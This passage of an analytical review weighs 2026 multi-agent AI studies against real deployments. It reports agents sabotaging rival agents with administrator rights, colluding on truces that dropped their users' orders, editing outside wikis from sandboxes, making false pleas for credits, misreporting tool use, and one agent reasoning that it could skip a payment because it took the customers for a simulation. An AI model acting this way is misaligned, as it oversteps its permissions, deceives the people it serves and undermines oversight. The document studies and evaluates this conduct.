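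This is more validation than most simulations get, but much of it is calibration, since the researchers chose the scaffold by how well it matched the human data. Checking the new predictions against human behavior would be the real test. In one of them, 65% of agents punished when others would find out and 49% when nobody would. Cross and colleagues read this as a sign that people punish partly out of conviction, but they did not test it on people. Every agent punished before it had a persona, so the 49% may mostly reflect the personas, which another language model wrote.

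The more useful finding for deployed agents is that behavior depended heavily on the scaffold. A few added prompts changed whether the same model punished everyone or only some, and whether it rewarded punishers or ignored them. A company's agent without those prompts may behave like the simplest simulated version.

Enforcement can also backfire. In Bin Tareaf's tests, the option to punish lowered contributions in some models. Agents could give up one point to take three from another player, and in the typical model they did so in 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most points on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished. Low contributions may also have provoked punishment, so the correlation doesn't prove that punishment caused all of the decline. These results don't contradict Cross and colleagues' study, because Bin Tareaf tested small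 models without that study's extra prompts, and the agents imposed fines instead of excluding anyone. Together, the two studies suggest that giving agents the means to enforce a norm doesn't ensure that they will follow it.

### A wiki full of agents

The best evidence from outside a simulation comes from a few small German wikis. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit these wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions using public statistics. The agents began leaving questions and answers for others working on the same task, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each was active for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so they could only pass on information by leaving it on the wikis.

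De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, examined 17 choices of wording or style, such as whether to call the fourth round of a task "R4" or "#4". An agent's chance of using one form was close to that form's share on the page it was editing. They describe this as

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where ρ is the share of form A on the page, μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. These last two numbers capture habits that the agents bring with them. They added up to only 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki, but to 0.28 for matters such as capitalization and number formats, where the model already had a habit.

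Each page was fairly consistent, but pages differed, and the wiki as a whole never settled on one form. The formula explains this, because when a coined term makes up 60% of the uses on a page and μ_A and μ_B are equal, the next agent uses it about 59% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With the same 60% majority, an agent with a β of 3.75 in the thousand-agent experiment would have chosen it 82% of the time. The comparison is rough because the wiki agents used other models and were writing messages, not voting, but it gives a reason to doubt that deployed agents will follow majorities as strongly as simulated ones.

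Agents on the same page were often doing the same task, so some of their shared wording may have come from the task's instructions rather than from copying. The same problem affects the agents' usernames, which tended to reuse parts of recent names. "OECD" became a popular part on 20 June, but some tasks required statistics that the OECD publishes. The logs don't show what each agent read. The evidence for copying is strongest where the page and the wiki's list of recent edits would have led agents to different choices. Agents followed the page in 72% of these 348 cases.

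De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes first, or while the wiki is quiet, can steer the agents that come later. This is plausible, particularly for coined terms, because newcomers had no older habit to replace, whereas committed agents in the naming game had to outlast the others' memories. But nobody has tested it by planting a term, and agents that copy an abbreviation may be more careful about copying an instruction. The study also measured only copying, not whether agents objected when others used a different form, so the copied forms were at most local conventions.

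The agents were in an evaluation, not working for customers, and they all came from one developer. But nobody designed the wiki as an experiment, so it is a much better comparison than another simulation.

### Moltbook and a simulated version of it

Norms are hard to identify on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. If hundreds of agents use the same phrase, they may have copied it from one another, they may run on the same model, or their owners may have told them to write it. Researchers can read the public posts but not the owners' instructions. To separate these causes, they would need to know what each agent had been told and what it had read before posting. To show that a shared behavior is a norm, they would also have to check whether agents that broke it drew any reaction.

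*Does Safety Molt?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) avoided these problems by simulating a network like Moltbook, with thousands of agents interacting over a simulated month. It tested whether agents would reveal private information. OpenAI models violated privacy at a rate of 45.3%, compared with about 20% in CIMemories, an existing test without the social setting. The first rate is about 2.3 times as high as the second, though the conference summary says that violations nearly doubled. Because the rates come from different tests, some of the difference may be due to the questions or the kind of information involved.

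Agents were also eight times as likely to reveal something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. A harmful convention could be spreading, and the copying on the wiki makes that more believable. But two agents in the same conversation face the same invitation to share, so the second might have revealed the information anyway. Researchers could test this by showing agents identical conversations with and without the first disclosure. Explicitly instructing agents to protect privacy helped only a little, leaving the disclosure rate above 37.8%.

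### Which deployments have the right conditions?

If a company runs many copies of one model on a shared code base, the copies may choose the same names before any of them has read another's work, as in Anthropic's experiment. Conventions can also form without memory of earlier sessions, because the files preserve earlier choices, as the wiki did, and without a reward for agreement, since the wiki agents copied one another without a score. Judging by the wiki, each part of the code would develop its own style, and the first files would have a large influence. The company would probably have to specify a style to get the same one everywhere.

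The simulations are harder to apply to purchasing agents from different companies. These agents may run on different models, which can favor different options, while all the naming game experiments described here used one model per population. If two agents meet once and keep no record, neither can learn what the other's previous partners did. The simulations then give little reason to expect a convention, even if both agents would benefit from one. That could change if a marketplace displayed past deals, or if the same agents met repeatedly and remembered their earlier meetings.

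Neither deployment has by default everything agents need to enforce a norm. Agents must be able to recognize one another later, find out who broke the norm, and respond in some way, such as refusing to deal with the offender. A marketplace with lasting identities and public reviews could provide all of this. Its operator should still test whether penalties improve the behavior of the models its customers use, since penalties in SILICA sometimes made behavior worse.

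## What do simulated conflicts show about conflict between deployed agents?

Agents can come into conflict because they need the same scarce resource or because their instructions cannot all be carried out. Two studies from 2026 set up such conflicts, and both included agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated town, ten agents running on this model committed no violence, theft or arson in 15 days. In a shared software project, three copies of the model sabotaged one another, and most runs ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement. Neither result shows how the model behaves in general.

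### Five towns

The town is from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a platform for studying agents over weeks instead of hours. The town has more than 40 locations, and agents have over 120 tools. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents can get by persuading the others to vote them a grant, asking for a gift, or stealing. Agents can also pass laws if 70% of them agree.

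The researchers ran five towns of ten agents for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The researchers counted each successful punch, theft or act of arson as a crime. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the proposal counts for the two shortest-lived towns come from Gizmodo.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Votes |
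|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55% to 85% in favor |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, close to 55% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Ten proposals, of which 80% passed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | Two proposals, no votes |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was far higher because Grok's agents died sooner. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought and died because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

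Claude's town was peaceful, but its agents were not always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' messages against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits it didn't need, more than in any other town. These came from only a few episodes, because a false plea sent to five agents counted as five cases. The 98% approval rate may also exaggerate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed once seven of the ten agents supported it, so opponents who hadn't yet voted were not counted.

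Some of the crime figures don't match. The post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown also lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while the paper's account of her campaign gives 56. These discrepancies don't affect the contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's, but they make smaller differences hard to trust.

### Punching as a way to gain influence

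The researchers offered violence as one of the agents' options. Every agent had a need called influence, and its prompt listed ways to restore it. An agent could get a proposal accepted, write a good blog post, post on the public billboard, or assert "social dominance" through physical contact such as punching, intimidating, kissing or hugging. The researchers then stated in the prompt that physical violence was criminal. A blog post had to pass a quality review, but a punch or a hug only required another agent nearby.

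Akkil and colleagues write that they gave agents explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But the five articles of the town's original constitution don't ban theft, violence or arson. The prompt described theft as illegal, and the rule against arson appeared only in the description of the arson tool. Agents were to use that tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which restricts arson but also suggests when a character should commit it.

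Some roles also called for conflict, which encourages role-play. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intelligence specialist" was told to take what it could.

The researchers say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, which is a reasonable aim. The Claude agents' refusal to use the tools is informative because they had the means and some encouragement. But a deployed purchasing agent has no arson tool, so we can't use the number of fires in Gemini's town to estimate how often such an agent would damage a competitor's property.

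### Is the violence due to the model?

Akkil and colleagues argue that a high crime count under identical rules shows that the tendency to coerce others comes from the model, not the environment. The five towns suggest that the choice of model made a large difference in this environment, but they can't show how much the environment contributed, because it was the same in all of them.

To separate the effects of the model and the environment, researchers would have to run each model with and without the tools for theft and arson and the listing of punching as a way to gain influence. Suppose that removing these features cut the crimes in Gemini's town from 683 to 20 and left Claude's at zero. The model would still explain the original difference between the towns, but the features would explain nearly all of Gemini's crimes. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that blocks dangerous actions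 whatever the agent decides, which makes sense only if the environment matters too.

Sonnet 4.6's record in the software project is further evidence against blaming the model alone. The contrast may exist because the town's tools were labeled "illegal" or "criminal", while the agents in the software project had ordinary administrator powers without such labels. Researchers could test this by removing the labels in the town or adding them in the software project.

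Some details besides the model also varied. Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, so an agent might have acted out that model's reputation. The Grok agents also used a version without step-by-step reasoning, which may explain some of their violence.

The published results come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but they don't give the number of runs. If three runs out of three ended in collapse, the true probability of collapse could still be as low as 37%, because three collapses in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. With five out of five, it could be as low as 55%. Ten agents in one town don't count as ten separate tests, since one fight can involve several of them. The researchers caution against reading the results as causal claims about the models, which seems inconsistent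 with attributing the violence to the model, as they do.

### Did mixing the models change how they behaved?

Claude agents committed no violations in their own town, but committed two thefts and an act of intimidation in the mixed town. Violations by Grok agents fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that agents adjust to the standards of those around them.

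One agent, Kade, committed all three Claude violations in a single quarrel. Flora, who ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened her and then stole from her twice. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate, but not that Kade had adopted Flora's standards. Kade harmed nobody else, and nobody in the all-Claude town had burned down a house to provoke its agents. To test this, the researchers could put one scripted arsonist in an all-Claude town. If the Claude agents there retaliated as Kade did, provocation would be enough to explain Kade's behavior.

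The drop among Grok agents also has several possible causes, because the two towns differed in the roles Grok agents held as well as in the models they lived alongside. In the all-Grok town, the fighting began when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator. Anchor hit back, and about an hour later Flora stole from Anchor. In the mixed town, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini, and the three Grok agents were Blackbox, a scientist and an architect.

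Retaliation alone could produce a large difference. If each offense provokes k further offenses on average, and k is below 1, then one unprovoked offense leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the total is ten offenses. If nobody retaliates, it is one. Grok agents could therefore commit far fewer offenses in a group that retaliates less, even if they were just as ready to start a fight.

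Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations in Akkil and colleagues' breakdown for the mixed town. These figures fit the peaceful majority that they credit with restraining Grok, but not the violent majority that they elsewhere describe as surrounding the Claude agents.

In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. Such spread would be better evidence of drift than Kade's quarrel, because the next victim may not have provoked anyone. The researchers could check for it by comparing how often agents attack a third party after witnessing or suffering a crime with how often they do so in similar hours without a crime.

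The company's post links the levelling off of crime in the mixed town to the deaths of seven of the ten agents. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

### What 15 days can add

The researchers have a good argument for long simulations. Companies want agents that work for weeks, and an agent that passes an hour-long test may still change as its memory fills up and other agents respond to it. The GPT-5-mini agents would probably have looked harmless in a short test, even though they were failing to get the energy they needed. In the Claude town, the automatic classifier flagged nothing in the first nine days, so a week-long run would have missed the false pleas for credits.

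Adam Binksmith, whose organization runs the AI Village, also tells Shaastra that researchers need to study agents' long-term behavior as people hand over larger tasks, but he isn't assessing the results from Emergence World. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, calls the simulation a cautionary tale but quotes only the people who created it.

In Grok's town, the first punch came within hours, and half the agents had committed a violation by the end of the first day. Violence therefore didn't require 15 days, although Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers believe the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

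Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had diverged within a week, and they hope developers can use early signs to predict later trouble. The published runs can't test this properly, because someone who knew only which model each town used might have predicted the outcomes equally well. To test it, researchers need many runs of the same model, some that collapse and some that don't.

They also describe Emergence World as "not a sandbox" because its agents receive live news, New York weather and information from the internet. This makes the agents' input more varied, but a sandbox mainly limits what agents can do to the outside world, and the fires and thefts changed only entries in the simulation's database. Live information also makes a run harder to repeat, since the news will be different next time.

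### Three agents with contradictory orders

The software project is the Claude Code experiment that Anthropic based on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had a virtual computer and access to a fourth machine, which held a Python program that each agent had to rewrite in a different language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

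Agents built on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled each other's accounts, set up programs that repeatedly shut down the others' software, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Anthropic then classified how each conflict ended. It counted a lockout as settlement by force, a run in which all but one agent gave up as settlement by passivity, and an agreement among all three as a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Given random variation across 120 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 is probably between about 94% and 99.5% for this prompt and task.

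Agents that reach a truce may have sabotaged each other first. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better and can use force more quickly. A company worried about damage would therefore want to know how much sabotage preceded the truce, as well as how the conflict ended.

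Some truces also left users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. In one run, the agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. This is better than an endless fight, but the agents settled a question that belonged to the people who gave the orders, and to those people a truce can look like collusion.

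### Closer to deployment, but with things missing

This experiment is a much better guide to deployed coding agents than the towns are. The agents used a commercial coding tool for work that companies actually assign. They had no action designed for sabotage, but found ways to obstruct one another with general-purpose tools. The 120 episodes also show how much the outcome varies, which can't be seen from one published run.

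The actions available to the agents still mattered. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that it could remove the others' access because it had full administrator rights. An agent that could change only its own files couldn't lock the others out, though it might find another way to interfere. Anthropic could repeat the experiment with narrower permissions to see whether the agents stop fighting, ask for help sooner or look for a way around the limits.

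Anthropic also used three copies of one model in each episode. In a real dispute, agents from different companies may run on different models, have different permissions and answer to owners who can complain or sue. A truce requires every agent's consent, so one agent that refuses can prevent it. But two owners who notice the problem might quickly settle it between themselves.

Many agents asked for a human to intervene, but the results don't show what would have happened if someone had answered promptly. Four hours without human input is also far longer than most turns in Claude Code. An agent that checks in after ten minutes may reveal the contradictory orders before much damage occurs.

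Finally, the rate of sabotage in deployment also depends on how often agents clash, which the experiment can't measure because it starts with a clash. Anthropic had seen related behavior in deployment, which makes the scenario realistic but doesn't show how often it occurs. Companies could estimate this from their records by counting how often two agents had permission to change the same system and how often their instructions conflicted.

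### Wargames

In a wargame, players act as opposing sides in a crisis. Researchers have had language models play wargames to find out whether AI might push governments towards war. In the best-known early study, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date.

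In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

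No model ever gave in or withdrew, although all of them could. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. However, every game produced a winner, so a model that withdrew could expect to lose. A government has goals besides beating its opponent, such as keeping its citizens alive. The game also included random accidents, which always replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one.

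Deadlines seemed to change which models won. Against the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne treats this as a natural experiment on time pressure, but the scenarios also differed in what was at stake, and there were very few games of each kind. A cleaner test would run every scenario both with and without a deadline.

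In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without having them interact, which allowed many more repetitions. They put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

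Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked one of them 40% of the time. Most of the nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58%. It could therefore be described as either dangerous or restrained, depending on which figure one reports.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a different choice early on could easily change the course of a game. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but they couldn't test this with their design.

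The fixed menu is a limitation here too, because it can leave out actions a model would otherwise suggest, such as calling the other side or waiting for better information. Jensen and colleagues therefore added "None of the above" when they repeated some questions. Crisis simulations should probably offer that option routinely, or let models write their own proposals before showing them a list.

### Are models more aggressive than experts?

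Comparing models with people can help show whether a model is unusually aggressive or whether the scenario would make almost anyone escalate. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive.

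Experts and models faced the same artificial crisis, so its artificiality can explain the difference between them only if it affected them differently. It might have, since an expert in a wargame may worry about looking reckless to colleagues, while a model may continue the story in the most dramatic way. The comparison also needs repeating with each new model, though the human results should last longer.

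Real use of models would also differ from the game. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to cause harm by influencing those humans than by making the decision itself. A more relevant experiment would give some experts advice from a model and others advice from a human analyst, then compare their decisions. Aggressive advice might make the experts more aggressive, or it might make them distrust the adviser.

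### How long does a conflict result stay valid?

Conflict results can go out of date as quickly as the merge rates in Anthropic's game-building experiment did. Agents with contradictory orders usually failed to make peace when they ran on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, but almost always succeeded when they ran on Mythos 5. The town results have a similar problem, because Akkil and colleagues used some cheaper models and say the developers' best models might have behaved differently.

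Some traits may persist across model generations. Payne sees strong parallels between the models' styles in his nuclear games and those of older models from the same developers in an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament. But resemblance in style is hard to measure, and a company couldn't use it to predict whether the next model will sabotage the agents it works with. Newer models also don't always behave better, as the return of price-fixing with Claude Fable 5 showed.

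Old results also remain useful as long as people keep using old models. Suppose 20% of coding agents still run on an older model that refuses to make peace, and agents meet in random groups of three. About 49% of groups (1 − 0.8³) would include at least one of these older agents and could fail to reach a truce, even though four agents in five run on a model that almost always makes one with its own copies. Anthropic could test whether a newer agent can talk an older one into a truce by mixing the models.

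Every model Anthropic tested began with sabotage, and only the endings improved between generations. The initial sabotage is therefore the result most likely to hold for later models. It is a reason to expect trouble when the next Claude model receives contradictory orders and administrator rights, but it can't be used to predict how often the agents will reach a truce. To measure that rate, Anthropic would have to repeat the 120 episodes, which take 480 hours in sequence or four hours if they all run at once.

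## How often have simulations predicted what deployed agents did?

The hardest test of a simulation is to check a forecast against later behavior, and such tests are rare. For example, a forecast that the next Claude model will sabotage its rivals, as earlier ones did in Anthropic's coding experiment, can be checked when the model comes out. OpenAI has compared forecasts with its chatbot's later behavior, with fairly good results. For groups of language model agents, a few simulated settings have a real counterpart, but apparently nobody recorded a forecast for any of them beforehand.

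### What a fair score needs

To score a simulation fairly, researchers have to record its forecast before they see the outcome, then measure the same thing in the real setting. They also have to count the failures it missed and its false alarms, as well as its correct predictions.

Suppose a simulation of 100 planned deployments gives a warning about 40 of them. Ten of the 100 later go wrong, including eight with a warning. The simulation caught 80% of the failures, but 32 of its 40 warnings were false alarms. A simulation that gave a warning about every deployment would have caught all ten failures, but it would have been useless because it couldn't distinguish them from the 90 deployments that didn't go wrong.

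The score also needs to be compared with that of a simple forecast. Weather forecasters, for example, check whether their forecasts are more accurate than always predicting that tomorrow will be like today.

### OpenAI's forecasts for a chatbot

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation:

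1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply for known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
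5. After the release, they grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, were close to true advance predictions. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but included a software change the team made after the model's release. For the three earlier releases, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

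They first checked whether deployment simulation could predict which kinds of misbehavior would become more common and which less. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused misbehavior before, predicted 7 of the same 13 correctly (54%), about the same as chance. Across all tracked categories, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, deployment simulation was correct 84% of the time.

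With only thirteen cases, the method's true accuracy could be as low as about 64%, even if the cases were independent. The researchers could also identify which changes were large only after the release. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often a forecast of a large increase comes true, which the 92% doesn't measure.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers counted how often deployment simulation came closer to the real rate than two simpler forecasts did. One forecast reused the previous model's rate, and the other was based on the challenging prompts.

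| Change in the real rate | Closer than "no change" | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

In the main preregistered statistical test, deployment simulation did not predict rates of misbehavior better than assuming they would stay the same from one model to the next. Many rates barely changed between models, and in those cases the simulation's bias made its forecasts worse than that assumption. Its forecasts for three of the models correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but assuming no change would probably produce a strong correlation too, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others.

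The researchers measure each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so forecasts of half and twice the real rate are both twofold errors. Most errors were no larger than twofold to fivefold. The worst for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a habit called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

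To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in deployment, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed slightly from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

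The method has only a short record of predicting new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers established only after release that the audit would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, and they found none. Simulations are unlikely to reveal rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

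The simulated conversations look real. A detector running on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### Tools and public data

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. Researchers can't test an unreleased model on live systems, since it might cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent.

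Another copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same job. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

This tests face validity, with a language model as the judge, and a simulated tool response can look right but still lead the agent to act differently than it would after the real response. More usefully, when GPT-5.4 redid its own jobs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were similar to those in the real records. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, which will be a better test.

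Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

That accuracy is surprisingly good for such old data, but it doesn't extend to agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked separately at six kinds of misbehavior related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a job is finished. The prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had at most two user messages, which gives a model little opportunity to misreport a long job.

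### Why the method doesn't yet cover groups

Deployment simulation needs only one new reply per conversation, because everything before that reply is already recorded. In a group, however, agents read each other's replies. If a developer replaces the model, the new agents will write different messages, so the old records no longer show what those agents would read.

If h stands for everything an agent has read so far, the forecast and the real rate are

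forecast = Σ p_old(h) × r_new(h)

real rate = Σ p_new(h) × r_new(h)

Here r_new(h) is how often the new model misbehaves after reading h, and p_old(h) and p_new(h) are how often agents encounter h under the old and new models.

Suppose the new agents cheat on a task half the time if another agent has just suggested it, and never otherwise. In the old records, one reply in 1,000 follows such a suggestion, so the forecast is 0.05%. But if the new agents suggest cheating often enough that one reply in five follows a suggestion, the real rate is 10%. That is 200 times the forecast, even though the researchers measured r_new perfectly.

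With ChatGPT users, using the previous model's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own was a minor problem. It caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, presumably because people ask for much the same things whichever model answers. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns of a conversation and saw no clear improvement.

Forecasting what a group of agents will do would require simulating many turns. Researchers would have to start from a recorded situation and let all the agents continue, with simulated tools that stay consistent between them. For example, if one agent saves a file, the others have to be able to find it. Small errors could also grow as the agents respond to one another. Each group would count as one observation, so a million messages might come from only a few hundred independent cases.

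### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Without recorded forecasts for groups of agents, the next best evidence comes from comparing simulations with similar real cases. For example, simulated pricing programs had kept prices high, and petrol stations' margins also rose once all local competitors used pricing software, but that software didn't use language models. The best-documented comparison involving language models began with a single agent.

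*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A formula simulated the customers. For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price, and the program adjusted daily sales for the price, the weather and the day of the week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. Its worst run ended with $476. In one run it mistakenly treated a delivery as having arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. It then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee was still being charged.

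Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then tested how the simulation would translate to the physical world. In 2025 they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Customers messaged the model and talked it into discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

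Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools, and another agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. Comparing both phases with Vending-Bench shows what carried over:

| | Vending-Bench | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, then appeals to an authority | Yes, the FBI | Yes, Anthropic's security team |
| Gives in to customers who bargain | Impossible, since customers couldn't speak | Often |
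| Makes money | Yes, on average, with the best model | No at first, then in most weeks |
| Agents encourage each other's odd behavior | Not tested | Yes |

Of the behaviors seen in simulation, the breakdowns best matched what happened in deployment. One afternoon, the agent running the real shop made up a conversation with an employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and when people objected, it tried to send many emails to security.

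Bargaining with customers was new in the real shop. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the real shop did worse mainly because human customers could interact with the agent, which led to strange situations. Agents gave in to customers in more than one office and with more than one model. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, six models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, and one agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

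However, most of these customers worked at AI companies, and they usually tried to fool the agents several times a day. Customers at an ordinary shop would probably do this less often. The first shop was also partly simulated, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails never reached anyone outside the experiment.

Vending-Bench could not have shown how two managers would behave together. Anthropic introduced the chief executive to impose discipline, but that agent approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic thinks this was because both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". An earlier test had given some warning of this, as Anthropic notes that the chats resemble a state it had described in the system card for Claude 4. Andon Labs saw no power struggles,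 and its agents never tried to overrule or sidestep their chief executive in months of working under one.

None of this counts as a successful or failed forecast, because nobody had predicted the shop's profit and the shop used a different model from the ones in the published simulation. Andon Labs has since rebuilt the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from the real machines and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Any resemblance between the new version and the first shops is therefore a result of calibration, and only later shops can test the simulation's predictions.

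There will be deployed agents to test simulations' predictions against. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026. Andon Labs runs these deployments partly because it has doubts about simulation. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the company showed Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

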